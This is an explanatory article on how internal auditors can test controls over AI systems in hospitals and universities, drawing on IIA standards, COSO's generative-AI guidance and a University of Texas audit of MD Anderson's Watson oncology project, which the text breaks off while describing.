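# Can Internal Audit Verify the Controls on AI Systems in Hospitals and Universities?

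## What internal auditors do and how their control frameworks work

Internal audit is a unit inside an organisation, independent of its managers, that examines risks and controls and reports to the governing board or the board's audit committee. A control is an action, rule or technical feature meant to prevent, detect or correct an error or harm, such as a locked drug cabinet, a password or a second signature on a large payment. Many hospitals and universities have an internal audit unit, which checks payroll, purchasing, research grants and access to patient records. External auditors come from an outside firm and give an opinion on the yearly accounts.

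Hospitals and universities now use AI systems. Some draft clinical notes from audio of medical visits, some predict which patients will develop a dangerous infection, and some flag student essays as probably machine-written. Managers have set controls on these systems, such as approval committees, rules on use, or a requirement that a clinician read the draft note. A board that wants to know whether those controls work will ask its internal auditors, who will use methods their profession developed mostly for finances and ordinary software.

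### Whom the auditors answer to

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), an international membership body, sets the profession's rules. Under its *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), the head of the internal audit unit, known as the chief audit executive, reports directly to the board. The board authorises that person's appointment and removal and can meet them without senior managers present. The chief audit executive often also reports to a manager, ideally the chief executive, on administrative matters. The IIA warns about chief audit executives who report administratively to the finance chief and also audit the treasury, which the finance chief runs. A hospital auditor who reported to the head of IT would have the same problem auditing an AI tool that the head of IT had bought.

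Internal auditors provide both assurance and advice. Assurance is a reasoned statement of confidence that something meets stated criteria, and advice includes no such statement. An auditor who sits on a hospital's AI committee and comments on a draft policy may be very useful, but that work gives the board no assurance.

### How an engagement runs

Auditors call a single assignment an engagement. Suppose the objective of a hospital engagement is to find out whether people who leave their jobs lose access to patient records. The criterion, or desired state, comes from the hospital's policy, which requires IT staff to close each account within one day of the last shift. For evidence, the auditors get the year's list of leavers from the personnel department and the log of closed accounts directly from the records system, and compare them. If 40 of 600 accounts stayed open for more than a week,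 the gap between the policy and what the auditors observed is a finding.

The auditors then work out with managers why the problem occurred (perhaps the personnel department sends its list only once a month), judge how likely harm is and how bad it would be, and rate the finding accordingly. They also reach one overall judgment on the whole activity, often on a scale from satisfactory to unsatisfactory. The final report names the people who must fix the problem and states their deadline and any limits on the audit's scope. The auditors return later to confirm that managers have fixed the problem.

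Under the IIA's standards, audit evidence is sufficient only if another informed and competent person could repeat the work and reach the same conclusions. Evidence is more reliable when the auditor obtains it directly or from a source independent of the people under review. If auditors cannot get relevant evidence, they must decide whether to report that as a finding. This requirement is relevant when a software vendor holds the evidence.

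The whole procedure depends on the criterion. The example above was easy because the policy contained a number. If a hospital has never decided how many errors it will tolerate in AI-drafted notes, its auditors have nothing to compare the notes with.

### COSO's five components

To decide what a sound set of controls includes, many auditors use the 2013 framework of the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a private body funded by five accounting and audit associations, including the IIA. The framework has five components, divided into 17 principles. A hospital's stock of opioids, which staff may be tempted to steal, can illustrate all five components.

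| Component | What it covers | Example from a hospital |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control environment (principles 1–5) | Integrity, board oversight, authority, competence, accountability | The board makes the chief pharmacist answerable for controlled drugs |
| Risk assessment (6–9) | Objectives, risks, fraud, significant change | The pharmacy lists the ways staff could divert opioids and revises the list when a new ward opens |
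| Control activities (10–12) | The controls themselves, including those over technology, and the policies behind them | Every month a pharmacist compares withdrawals from the drug cabinets with doctors' orders |
| Information and communication (13–15) | Getting relevant information to the people who need it | Ward managers receive a list of the withdrawals that match no order |
| Monitoring activities (16–17) | Checking that the other components work, and reporting weaknesses | Each quarter the chief pharmacist confirms that the monthly comparisons took place and reports any gaps |

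COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) applies all five components to AI without altering them, and states that they "do not prescribe a particular suite of technology". That generality is why the framework has lasted, but it also limits the guidance the framework gives. A hospital that follows it will monitor its AI tools, but the components do not specify what to measure or what error rate is too high.

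### The three lines model

COSO's framework sets out what an internal control system must contain, and the three lines model sets out who does the work. The first line runs the work and is responsible for its risks, the second (risk, compliance and security) advises and challenges the first, and the third, internal audit, independently checks both.

In a hospital clinic whose doctors use an AI scribe, software that drafts notes from recorded visits, the head of the clinic is in the first line. The hospital's privacy officer, who advises on the recordings and objects if the clinic keeps them too long, is in the second line, and the chief audit executive is in the third. At a university that screens essays with an AI detector, the dean whose lecturers use it might be in the first line, and the compliance officer who questions how lecturers treat accused students might be in the second. Internal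 audit is again in the third line.

The model grew out of finance. Protecht's *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026) begins its history in 2003, when the Financial Services Authority, a British regulator, noted that many firms had adopted "three lines of defence". The IIA popularised the idea in 2013. The IIA (2020) then dropped "Defense" from the name because it believed that organisations have to take risks as well as guard against them.

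The IIA has since revised the model again, in a version dated 8 July 2026 that replaces the earlier paper. The new version is one of the IIA's *Statements of Position*, the official pronouncements of its board of directors, and its main audience is now boards. Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, finds the core structure intact, with more on accountability, independence and coordination. Protecht, which sells risk-management software, also sees no material difference from the 2020 version.

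The wording for the second line did change. In *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines Model?*, Norman Marks, a commentator on governance and risk, prefers the new description, under which second-line roles offer expertise, support, monitoring and challenge, to older language about overseeing the first line. But he thinks it now covers so many people that the Three Lines Model no longer explains much. Information security staff, for example, both operate controls and advise others on them. This overlap is a problem when auditing AI. A hospital's data science team may build a prediction model, advise wards on how to use it and then monitor how well it performs. Judging by an organisation chart, that team could belong to either line. An auditor who wants to rely on the team's monitoring has to ask who built the model, because the chart won't show that.

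The IIA's *Tone at the Top* (2026), a newsletter for boards, repeats the rule that the chief audit executive must coordinate with other providers of assurance and consider relying on their work. So auditors who cannot test a model themselves could rely on a second-line team, if one exists and has tested the model. Such close coordination is still rare. The newsletter cites a 2026 Wolters Kluwer survey of nearly 2,000 risk, audit and compliance professionals, in which 60% of organisations had not started on integrated assurance or were at an early stage, and 9% had a mature effort.

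### Testing a control

The most exact account of how to test a control comes from external audit. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of US listed companies, and its standard *AS 2201* sets out how they examine controls over financial reporting. Internal auditors at a hospital need not follow it, but they use the same ideas.

It separates two properties. Design effectiveness is whether a control would achieve its aim if competent people carried it out as described. Operating effectiveness is whether they did carry it out properly, and whether it worked, over a period. Consider the pharmacist's monthly comparison of withdrawals with orders. As a design it has a hole: a nurse who withdraws the ordered dose, gives the patient half and pockets the rest will never appear in it. Its operation could fail separately, if the pharmacist skipped August, or did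 the comparison every month without knowing what a suspicious pattern looks like. (The PCAOB counts the competence and authority of the person performing the control as part of operating effectiveness.)

Auditors have four usual ways of gathering evidence, which the PCAOB ranks from weakest to strongest.

- Inquiry: the auditor asks the pharmacist whether the comparison takes place.
- Observation: the auditor watches the pharmacist do one.
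- Inspection: the auditor reads the twelve signed monthly reports.
- Re-performance: the auditor takes the same withdrawals and orders, does the comparison again and sees whether the same mismatches come out.

Inquiry alone is never enough to verify a control. Auditors can easily overrate inspection, because a signed report proves only that someone signed it. Only re-performance, in which the auditor repeats the pharmacist's work, would reveal that the pharmacist had been missing things.

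Two further rules from the same standard carry over well to AI. First, auditors have to test a control directly and cannot infer that it works because they found no errors in what it protects. A hospital's lack of reported incidents is therefore weak evidence that its AI controls work, especially if nobody was looking for incidents. Second, when an outside firm runs part of the process, a report by that firm's own auditor is evidence that the controls operate effectively only if the auditor tested them rather than just described them.

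The confidence an audit provides depends on how much testing the auditors do. The IIA distinguishes reasonable from limited assurance according to the nature, timing and extent of the procedures. Reasonable assurance is high confidence, but not certainty. For financial reporting, the PCAOB describes it as the level that would satisfy prudent officials in the conduct of their own affairs, and accepts that a control can be effective despite an occasional lapse. Limited assurance rests on less work. Auditors commonly express it by reporting that nothing came to their attention that suggested a problem, and a board member who skims the report can easily miss the difference.

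### Why one test of ordinary software can be enough

Human controls need repeated testing because people get tired, go on holiday and cut corners, which conventional software does not do. The Australian standard-setter AUASB (2021) says one benefit of IT for internal control is the ability to "consistently apply predefined business rules" across large volumes of transactions.

Suppose a hospital's prescribing system rejects any dose above the maximum for that drug. An auditor enters an order one milligram over the limit in a test copy of the system, which rejects it. Because the program is written to make the same comparison for every order, this one test covers every excessive dose of that drug that year, whoever the patient is.

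The PCAOB lets auditors extend this over several years through a procedure it calls benchmarking. They test the automated control once and use the result as a baseline. In later years they test the general controls over program changes, access to programs and computer operations, and verify that the automated control has not changed, for instance by checking a report of when programmers last compiled the code. If the general controls are effective and the automated control is unchanged, they may conclude that it still works without retesting it, though after some time they must set a new baseline. Benchmarking works especially well for purchased software when the vendor doesn't let customers access the source code, because the chance of a change is then remote.

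The permission has conditions, even for simple programs. A control may depend on a table of data, as the dose check depends on its table of maximum doses, and an error in the table can make the control fail even if the program is correct. Settings can also change and change back. Insight Magazine, from the Illinois CPA Society, gives the example of software that matches invoices above $50 with orders and receipts. If someone temporarily raises the threshold to $50,000, invoices between the two amounts go unchecked, and an auditor who tested the control before or after that period would not detect the change. Such a control may need several tests at different times of year.

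### What machine learning breaks

Machine-learning systems derive their behaviour from data rather than from a written rule, which makes it harder to generalise from one case to the next. A sepsis prediction model will usually give the same score twice for identical patient data. But a correct score for one patient is little evidence that the next patient's score will be correct, because the model doesn't check both patients against a single written rule, such as a dose limit.

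Generative systems can also produce different outputs from the same input. An AI scribe can turn one recording into two different notes, one of which leaves out an allergy. COSO describes generative AI as "probabilistic, not deterministic" and advises organisations to treat its outputs as claims that need validation. Re-performance is weaker evidence here too, because an auditor who reruns the recording and gets a good note has not shown that the note in the patient's file was good.

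Drift is a change in performance over time as data, users or the model change. It can happen even when the software is unchanged. For example, if a hospital takes over a clinic with older patients, or doctors start recording symptoms differently, a model that learned from the old pattern gets worse. An auditor who checked compilation dates would not detect this. The PCAOB describes a simpler version of the problem, warning that a control which assumes only positive amounts will fail once negative ones appear in the file. An auditor can list such assumptions for a simple program, but nobody can list them all for a model that learned from hundreds of thousands of records.

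The PCAOB's confidence in purchased software depended on the program not changing. Many AI tools, however, run on the vendor's computers, and the vendor can replace the model overnight without telling customers. COSO notes that customers have limited visibility of model updates and their frequency. A contract that fixes the model version and requires notice of changes would restore part of the basis for that confidence, but it would not address drift.

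The auditors' standards still apply. The shortcut for testing software has always had conditions, and a machine-learning system often doesn't meet them, so auditors have to test it repeatedly and on many cases, as they would a human control.

### Four questions to ask of any audit

Auditors can look into an AI system and come back with answers to quite different questions.

1. Is there a rule?
2. Was it followed?
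3. Does the control catch errors?
4. Does the system perform acceptably?

Suppose a hospital requires doctors to read and correct every AI-drafted note before signing it. An auditor can read the policy to find out whether the rule exists, and check the system's signature log for partial evidence of whether doctors follow it. A governance audit, which examines policies, committees, inventories and approvals, relies mostly on records like these. This work is inexpensive, uses skills every audit team has, and can reveal serious failures.

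To test whether the doctors' review catches errors, the auditor needs drafts with known errors and a count of how many remain after review. If doctors signed every note in the sample but corrected 20 of 50 planted errors, the log would show full compliance with the review rule even though the control missed most of the errors.

Whether the scribe performs acceptably is a separate question. To answer it, the auditor needs a performance test that compares the scribe's drafts with what patients and doctors actually said on a defined set of visits, preferably the hospital's own. A very accurate scribe might do little harm even under careless review, at least until the vendor changed the model. The auditor also needs a definition of "acceptable". Doctors make mistakes in their own notes, so the hospital has to decide whether the scribe must be perfect or only as accurate as doctors.

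## What COSO and the Institute of Internal Auditors tell auditors to check

COSO and the IIA have both published voluntary guidance on AI that auditors can use. COSO's guidance covers generative AI and came out on 23 February 2026, according to Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI*. The IIA's framework covers AI in general. It was first published in 2017, and the current version dates from September 2024. Both documents describe many controls to look for but fewer tests, and neither specifies how many errors are too many.

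Five people wrote COSO's guidance: three professors who specialise in accounting or auditing, a managing director at the accounting firm EY and a finance director at Meta. Lamb (2026), in *COSO Issues GenAI Guidance*, lists internal auditors, managers, risk staff, external auditors and board committees among the guidance's intended readers.

A hypothetical example makes the guidance easier to judge. Suppose a hospital has given an AI scribe to 300 doctors, who use it for 200,000 visits a year. The vendor runs the software on its own computers. After each visit, the doctor reads the draft note, corrects it and signs it.

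### What the scribe does, in COSO's terms

COSO classifies generative AI systems by what they do, because product names and vendors change too fast. Its eight capability types run roughly from raw data to decisions.

| Capability type | What it means | In the hospital's scribe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data extraction and ingestion | Capturing raw data | Turns the recording into text |
| Data transformation and integration | Cleaning and combining data | Sorts the conversation under headings such as history and medication |
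| Automated transaction processing and reconciliation | Handling high-volume tasks, such as matching invoices to orders | Not used, unless notes trigger bills automatically |
| Workflow orchestration and autonomous task execution | Carrying out multi-step tasks with little human input | Not used, unless the scribe orders tests |
| Judgment, forecasting and insight generation | Producing forecasts or draft analyses | Suggests a diagnosis, if the hospital switches that feature on |
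| AI-powered monitoring and continuous review | Scanning activity for anomalies | Not used |
| Knowledge retrieval and summarization | Condensing large amounts of information | Cuts a 20-minute conversation to one page |
| Human–AI collaboration | Helping a person do a task through a chat-based interface | Gives the doctor a draft to edit and sign |

So the scribe belongs to at least four types at once, and COSO expects most real systems to belong to several. The classification helps an auditor because each type fails differently. If the patient said fifteen milligrams and the note records fifty, the error probably occurred in ingestion, and the auditor can find it by comparing the transcript with the audio. If the transcript contains a penicillin allergy and the note doesn't, the error occurred in the summary, and the auditor needs to compare the note with the transcript. An auditor who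 has only the signed note can't make either comparison.

In one of COSO's illustrative cases, a legal team used a generative tool to find a particular clause in supplier contracts. The tool was accurate on clean PDFs but much worse on scanned faxes, so the team began sending doubtful faxes to a person. Quarterly monitoring later caught a vendor update that had made the text recognition worse, and the team went back to the old version within 24 hours. In a hospital, the equivalent of a scanned fax might be a visit with an interpreter and a crying child in the room. If such visits are a small share of the total, an average over all visits would hide the problem.

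### Claims, reliance and validation

The guidance's basic rule is that people should treat AI output as a claim that needs validation. COSO wants human checking to be in proportion to the risk, and in legal, regulatory or other significant matters it suggests keeping the AI's help separate from the authoritative decision. An AI-drafted clinical note, for example, is a claim about what happened during the visit until the doctor's signature makes it an authoritative record that other clinicians will act on.

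Under COSO's definition, an organisation relies on AI when management depends on an AI system's output as part of the evidence that a control over financial reporting is well designed or works. In its example, software matches accounting entries to their supporting documents, and a manager approves the entries after looking only at the software's output. The organisation is relying on AI even though a human approved every entry. It would not be relying on AI if a person redid the matching, for all the entries or a sample, and documented the result. Organisations that rely on AI should record the prompt, configuration and model version, explain how they chose samples and resolved exceptions, and keep enough evidence to support the control. When they don't rely on AI, lighter evidence may be enough.

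This definition gives an odd result at a hospital. The billing office might check each bill against the clinical note to confirm that the visit took place as billed. If an AI scribe drafted the note, that check depends on AI output and could well count as reliance. But a cardiologist who changes a patient's medication based on the same note falls outside the definition, because prescribing is not a control over financial reporting.

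A hospital could apply the same reasoning outside financial reporting. A doctor who signs an AI's draft after reading only the draft would then be relying on the AI, much like the manager who looks only at the software's matches. Unlike the manager, the doctor remembers the visit, and that memory may be a good check two minutes later but a poor one at the end of a clinic of 25 patients.

COSO lists five validation approaches that it regards as leading practice. They differ a lot in what they can detect when applied to the scribe.

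1. Human review ranges from redoing all of the AI's work to sampling the exceptions. Redoing the work means listening to the whole recording, which would cost the doctor more time than the scribe saves. Sampling exceptions works only if the scribe flags the passages it is unsure of, and generative AI can be "confidently wrong".
2. In performance testing, the hospital runs the scribe on cases with known answers. Staff could act out scripted visits, including hard ones with an interpreter or with two drugs whose names sound alike, and count the errors in the drafts.
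3. Multi-model validation compares independent models. A second vendor's scribe drafts a note from the same recording, and a person looks at the differences. The hospital could afford to do this for thousands of visits. But two models that mishear the same mumbled drug name will agree with each other.
4. Data analytics monitoring looks for anomalies or drift in the stream of outputs. If 30% of notes record an allergy in one week and 22% do in the week after a vendor update, something has changed. The figures don't show which notes are wrong, though, and a fault that was there from the first day never appears as a change.
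5. Third-party validation is an independent review or certification. An official approval scheme, such as Ontario's for AI note-taking tools, would count. The auditor has to find out what the outside body tested, since a certificate for data security is no evidence about the notes.

COSO lets each organisation choose its own mix of approaches. For the scribe, monitoring and multi-model comparison can run all year at low cost, but neither compares a draft with what the patient said. Performance testing does, but a hospital that tests once a year may not discover a bad update for up to a year, so it also needs the year-round checks.

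### One control for each component

In an appendix, COSO gives sample controls for every capability type under each of the five components, with metrics and "artifacts", meaning tangible evidence that a control exists and works. The table below shows how one control per component might look when adapted to the scribe. The numbers in the last column stand for the four questions an audit can answer: whether there is a rule (1), whether people followed it (2), whether the control catches errors (3) and whether the system performs acceptably (4).

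| COSO component | Control at the hospital | Evidence the auditor collects | Question answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control environment | One named senior doctor owns the scribe and can suspend it | The written appointment, and records of any occasion when the owner restricted its use | 1, and 2 if the owner has ever had to act |
| Risk assessment | The hospital reassesses the risks before each new version of the model goes live | The vendor's list of releases, compared with the dates of the reassessments | 2 |
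| Control activities | The doctor checks and corrects every draft before signing | Drafts with planted errors, and a count of the errors left after review | 3 |
| Information and communication | The record keeps the draft, the signed note and the model version for every visit | An attempt to retrieve all three for 60 visits that the auditor picks | 2 |
| Monitoring activities | Each month a doctor scores 100 drafts against the recordings, and the hospital compares the error rate with its limit | The auditor's own clinical expert scores some of the same drafts without seeing the first scores | 4 |

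The entry in the last column depends as much on the evidence the auditors use as on the control. If they read only the twelve monthly scoring reports, they learn that somebody did the scoring, which answers question 2.

An auditor can complete a governance audit by collecting the documents on COSO's lists, which makes it easy to stop there. For summarisation tools, these documents are source inventories, review checklists, configuration logs, citation policies and sign-off records.

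The metrics come closer to performance but need care. One of them is the percentage of summaries that needed correction during review. Suppose doctors correct 2% of the scribe's drafts. Either the scribe is very good or the doctors are skimming, and the figure alone cannot tell the two apart. Planted errors can. If doctors catch 18 of 20 planted errors, the true share of faulty drafts is probably a little over 2%. If they catch 5 of 20, it is nearer 8%, and three quarters of the faulty drafts are going into patients' records uncorrected. (This assumes one error per faulty draft, and real errors about as easy to spot as the planted ones.)

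COSO's principles also say that the people who configure an AI system should not review its output, so the IT team that set up the scribe's note template should not do the monthly scoring. Another principle is that organisations should store inputs, outputs and model versions. The scribe's input is a recording of a patient talking about an illness, which a hospital may want to delete within days to protect privacy. Once the recording is gone, nobody can check the draft against it. The guidance lists hidden health information as a risk and a retention plan as an artifact, but does not specify how long to keep anything. The hospital could keep a small random sample, say 100 recordings a month with the patients' consent, and decide this before the audit.

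### When one error is not a failure

If the dose check in an ordinary prescribing system accepts one order above the limit, the control is broken. One omitted allergy in 200,000 AI-drafted notes doesn't by itself show that a control is broken, because the AI is certain to make some errors. COSO therefore says that "the very definition of a 'control failure' may need to evolve". It expects organisations to replace a single pass or fail with tolerances on several measures, such as accuracy, data leakage, bias, explainability, security and how often the model changes.

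Auditors already allow for occasional lapses in controls that people carry out, and COSO would extend that allowance to software.

Management sets the tolerances, and so decides what counts as failure. A hospital that finds serious omissions in 4% of notes can ensure that it passes by then setting its limit at 5%. *Internal Audit of Artificial Intelligence Applied to Business Processes* (Tortosa Illana, Ausín Sánchez and colleagues) cites Standard 13.4 of the IIA's standards, which requires auditors to evaluate whether the board and senior management have established adequate criteria for judging the activity. Auditors can therefore challenge the limit by asking who chose 5%, when, and on what clinical reasoning. If no limit exists, they can report its absence as a finding, which may be the most useful result of auditing a new AI tool.

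A set of tolerances also needs a rule for combining them. High accuracy doesn't make up for a leak of patients' recordings, so the sensible reading is that the scribe must stay within every limit and that averaging the measures is meaningless.

### The IIA's own framework

The current version of the IIA's AI auditing framework, published in Portuguese as *Framework de Auditoria de Inteligência Artificial* (2024), has three domains: governance, management and internal audit. They follow the three lines model, with the first two lines combined under management. For controls, the IIA names COSO's framework as one that organisations can use, along with COBIT, a framework for governing IT, so an auditor can use the two bodies' documents together.

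In the recommended process, auditors first ask many departments how they use AI, because many organisations don't manage it centrally and no single person will know. The auditors then ask the data science team to explain each deployed algorithm, including its function, data sources and limitations. They help managers build an inventory of each tool's purpose, users and overseer. They ask executives whether an AI strategy exists and who is responsible for the risks. Next they check data quality, access rights and cybersecurity, including familiar items such as encryption and penetration testing (hiring someone to try to break in). For vendors, the IIA recommends obtaining a SOC report, an outside auditor's report on the vendor's controls, and writing a right to audit into the contract.

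At the invented hospital, auditors following this guidance would list the AI tools in use, possibly including some the hospital didn't know about, such as free chatbots that doctors paste notes into on their phones. They would also identify the scribe's owner and collect the vendor's security report and the contract, which may or may not include a right to audit. This information is useful because the hospital can't test a tool it doesn't know about, and without contractual rights it may never see how the vendor tested the scribe. But none of these steps involves comparing the scribe's notes with what happened during visits.

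The IIA lists sixteen desirable attributes of AI, including effectiveness, accuracy, fairness and safety, and advises organisations to set specific, measurable goals. A hospital that followed this advice would set its own numerical target for accuracy.

The IIA warns in the full text of its framework that AI changes so fast, and is so complex, that internal audit will probably be able to give only limited assurance. However, its English web page for the same framework says the framework "emphasizes reasonable assurance" (IIA, 2024). A board member who read only the web page would expect more assurance than the full text supports. The more cautious wording is the better guide because the IIA gives a reason for it, and because the procedures described around it (interviews, inventories and policy reviews) would rarely support high confidence in an AI system's output.

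The same page describes the framework's checklist as a quick-start guide for assessing how an organisation approaches, uses, manages and reports on AI. The IIA's *AI Framework Support Tools* have since added four questionnaires for members. One helps audit committees judge whether the audit plan covers AI, one helps risk managers assess how well management handles AI risks, and the other two help auditors assess the board's oversight and management's own controls. An August 2026 notice from IIA Belgium, *IIA AI Knowledge Center*, presents them as recent additions, together with a set of prompts for auditors who use AI in their own work. A questionnaire is a form of inquiry, so it is a reasonable start as long as auditors then check the answers against other evidence.

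### No binding requirement on AI

Since 2026 the IIA has also had binding rules on particular subjects, called Topical Requirements. They set the minimum that auditors must cover when they give assurance on a subject that their own risk assessment has marked as significant. For advisory work they are only recommended, according to the IIA's *What are Topical Requirements?* KPMG (2026) reports that the first, on cybersecurity, took effect on 5 February 2026. The IIA has also issued requirements on third parties and organisational behaviour, which take effect later in 2026, and plans one on organisational resilience.

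None of the IIA's Topical Requirements is about AI. Seeuws and Stroebel Powers (2025), who work on standards and guidance at the IIA, explain in *Topical Requirements Raise the Standard* that a subject qualifies only when practice around it is mature, as it is in cybersecurity. They say there is not yet agreement on how organisations should govern and control AI, so guidance and training suit it better for now.

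If the hospital's auditors rate the scribe's vendor as a significant risk, they must apply a minimum standard to the vendor relationship and to the security of the recordings, but no minimum standard applies to the accuracy of the notes.

### Where the performance tests are

ICAEW's *How IA should approach providing assurance over AI* (2026) says that the IIA's global standards do not require auditors to validate AI models technically. ICAEW, a professional body for chartered accountants based in England, agrees with this approach. It argues that most AI risk lies in governance, decisions, accountability and human oversight rather than in code. It also wants auditors to test how staff actually use AI, since a good policy that everyone ignores reduces no risk. That advice is sound, but the evidence that most of the risk lies outside the code is thin. ICAEW offers one figure, that more than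 60% of organisations using AI have not clearly documented who is accountable for AI-driven decisions. This shows that weak governance is common, but not that technical errors are rare. An AI scribe can still omit a patient's allergy even if it has a named owner, an approved policy and a trained user.

The IIA has nevertheless published performance tests, in the guide by Tortosa Illana and colleagues that cites the rule on criteria. Practitioners from companies such as Telefónica, Repsol and Mapfre wrote it for the IIA's Spanish institute, and the global IIA contributed to the English version. Much of its work programme is about governance, access and data quality, but in the part on performance measurement the auditors do three things that go beyond reading documents.

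Auditors pick one of the organisation's earlier back-tests at random, rerun it themselves and compare the outputs. A back-test runs the model on historical data for which the right answers are already known. For a model that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, they might rerun the scores for last March's patients and check whether the sensitivity (the share of true cases flagged) matches what the data science team reported.

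The auditors also redo a stress test, which means feeding the model extreme or odd data. In the guide's example, the model looks for unusual transactions, so the auditors insert some and see whether it flags them. They also examine the organisation's analyses of false positives and false negatives, and assess whether the metrics it chose are suitable and sufficient.

These tests do measure performance, and they suit an audit team because most of the design work is already done. But the auditors also inherit any flaws in that design. Rerunning a back-test shows that the data science team reported its result honestly. If the team left out patients with incomplete records or used a poor definition of sepsis, the rerun will repeat the mistake and produce the same result. If the organisation never ran a back-test, the auditors have nothing to rerun. They can report that the procedure is missing,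 but they won't know how the model performs.

The programme is weaker still for generative AI. Auditors check that the organisation documents and monitors its hallucination rate (how often the system makes things up) and has a procedure for evaluating how reliable the answers are, but they do not measure the rate themselves. They would therefore re-perform a test of the hospital's sepsis model but only inspect the paperwork for its scribe. The organisation sets the tolerance margins throughout the programme.

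COSO lists performance testing among its five approaches and warns that ongoing monitoring alone may miss a gradual loss of accuracy. It suggests periodic audits of a model's effectiveness on historical and hypothetical data, and says boards should be able to request independent validation. It doesn't say how many cases such an audit needs, who should decide which answers are correct, or what result would be bad enough to stop using the system.

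Another option is to treat the AI system as a model in the banking sense, with its own inventory, validation and limits on use. The IIA's *Assessing Model Risk Management* (2025) lists considerations for auditors starting this work and accompanies a longer practice guide on the subject. It is not mandatory either.

### Does a technology-neutral framework transfer?

The case for applying these frameworks to AI is that they don't depend on a particular technology. COSO's components describe what an organisation must have in place to achieve its objectives reliably, whether the work is done on paper, on a mainframe or with a language model. COSO says generative AI "changes the terrain on which the foundation is built", but someone still has to own an AI scribe, consider what could go wrong with it, check its output and tell the right people when it fails. David Wood, who co-wrote the guidance,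 says in Lamb's article that organisations which build on the established principles can have systems that are "both adaptable and audit ready".

COSO had earlier applied the same framework to robotic process automation, software bots that copy a clerk's clicks and keystrokes, without having to change the components. Keeping the same components also helps a hospital's board, which already receives audit reports built on them and can read one about an AI scribe without learning a new scheme.

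The precedent is weaker than it seems because those bots follow fixed rules, so an auditor could test one on a few cases and generalise, as with conventional software. It shows only that the framework can cover a new technology that behaves like older ones.

The opinion of Seeuws and Stroebel Powers also suggests that the frameworks do not transfer easily to AI. If they already covered AI, the IIA could write a minimum requirement for it now. It has not done so because the frameworks provide only headings, such as "control activities", and a field needs to be mature to have agreed controls to list under them. Cybersecurity has decades of such controls, whereas the control for AI scribes is mostly "a human checks it", and experiments are needed to measure how well humans check.

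The COSO guidance covers only generative AI, although COSO says its principles often apply to other kinds. This is the guidance's most obvious limit but perhaps its least serious. A sepsis model that produces a risk score is not generative, and neither is a detector that estimates whether a machine wrote a student's essay. COSO advises organisations to consider whether traditional machine learning would be more reliable than generative AI for a given task, so a hospital that takes this advice may end up outside the guidance's scope. An auditor can still use much of the guidance. Its profile for AI-powered monitoring covers acceptable rates of false alarms and missed cases, back-testing and regular recalibration, all of which also matter for a sepsis model or an essay detector.

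The examples concern invoices, accruals, contracts, cash-flow forecasts, marketing summaries and letters to shareholders. Health information appears as something to keep private, and the possibility that it could be clinically wrong hardly ever comes up. Deloitte's monitoring suggestions have the same slant toward business, covering transaction volumes, transaction sizes and how often people override the system.

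In one of COSO's cases, an AI process failed to record an expense because a supplier had switched from monthly to quarterly bills. Staff caught the omission at the end of the month, when they compared the totals with what they expected, and an adjustment the following month corrected it. Accounts have to add up, so missing items tend to show up somewhere. Clinical notes have no equivalent check, so if an AI scribe leaves out an allergy, the first sign of the error may be a patient's reaction to a drug.

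It is harder to leave error tolerances to management in a hospital than in a finance department. Accountants can express almost every error in money and compare the total with the year's income. Clinical errors can't be added up this way, because one wrong dose matters more than a hundred misspelled street names. A single accuracy figure is therefore close to useless, and a hospital needs separate limits for errors that could injure someone and errors that merely annoy. Neither COSO nor Tortosa Illana and colleagues propose grading errors like this or offer a threshold for clinical harm. COSO writes for every industry and could hardly do so. The most important criterion in the audit therefore has to come from somewhere else, and the hospital's own clinicians are the obvious people to write it.

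The limit the clinicians choose also determines how much work the audit takes. Suppose they allow no more than 1% of signed notes to contain an error that could injure the patient. At 200,000 visits a year, that still allows 2,000 dangerous notes, so the clinicians may want a lower limit. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, the auditors need a random sample of about 300 notes with no dangerous errors. A clean sample of 50, a respectable size for many audit tests, would be consistent with a true rate of almost 6%. If the clinicians tighten the limit to one note in 1,000, the sample grows to about 3,000. At 20 minutes for each note and its recording, that is 1,000 hours of work for somebody with clinical training.

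## Two University of Texas audits: the Watson cancer project and AI governance in 2026

Most internal audit reports never leave the institution, so outsiders rarely see how auditors reached their conclusions. Government auditors, such as those who examined Ontario's approval of AI note-taking tools, publish more, but they don't work for a hospital's board. Texas is a partial exception because state law requires public bodies to post their audit plans and yearly audit results online. The University of Texas (UT) System, a group of universities and hospitals, published its *Annual Audit Report* (2017) under that law. It also posts many individual reports but keeps some results confidential.

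Two of its reports concern AI. A 2017 report covers a cancer advice system at a hospital, and a June 2026 report covers the governance of AI at a health sciences university. Two reports from one university system are weak evidence of what auditors do elsewhere, but they show which tests the auditors ran to reach a published conclusion.

### The Oncology Expert Advisor

IBM's Watson became famous in 2011, when it beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* Lynda Chin, then a senior scientist at MD Anderson Cancer Center, a UT hospital in Houston, approached IBM about using it to improve cancer treatment. The hospital signed its first contract with IBM in June 2012. According to *Applying Artificial Intelligence to Address the Knowledge Gaps in Cancer Care*, a research paper on the system, the product, called the Oncology Expert Advisor, would summarise a patient's history, recommend treatment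 options and advise on managing the patient's care. The hope was that doctors in ordinary clinics could offer the same standard of care as MD Anderson's specialists.

The project began with one blood disorder, expanded to five types of leukaemia eight months later, and added lung cancer two years after that. The technology magazine CIO counted twelve extensions of the IBM contract. After more than four years, MD Anderson had spent $62 million, including almost $40 million on IBM and over $21 million on the consulting firm PwC, nearly all of it without the board's approval. In September 2016, doctors were still not using the system to treat patients, and IBM had just stopped supporting it.

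The UT System's audit office reviewed the purchasing that autumn, and the university published the review on 31 January 2017. The office was not part of MD Anderson, which mattered because Chin was married to the hospital's president, Ronald DePinho.

The reviewers checked how contracts were awarded and invoices approved, as auditors would for any large purchase. According to The Medical Republic's *When it comes to medical care, the dreams of artificial intelligence*, they found that MD Anderson had awarded only one of the seven service agreements through competition. The other six were worth $51.4 million, and for two of them the hospital had never formally justified and approved the lack of competition. The reviewers also sampled ten invoices for evidence that someone had reviewed and approved each one before payment. They found proper evidence for two. Three had email chains that did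 not show staff following the procedure, and for four the staff remembered a spoken approval but had no documents. The evidence for the tenth was inconclusive.

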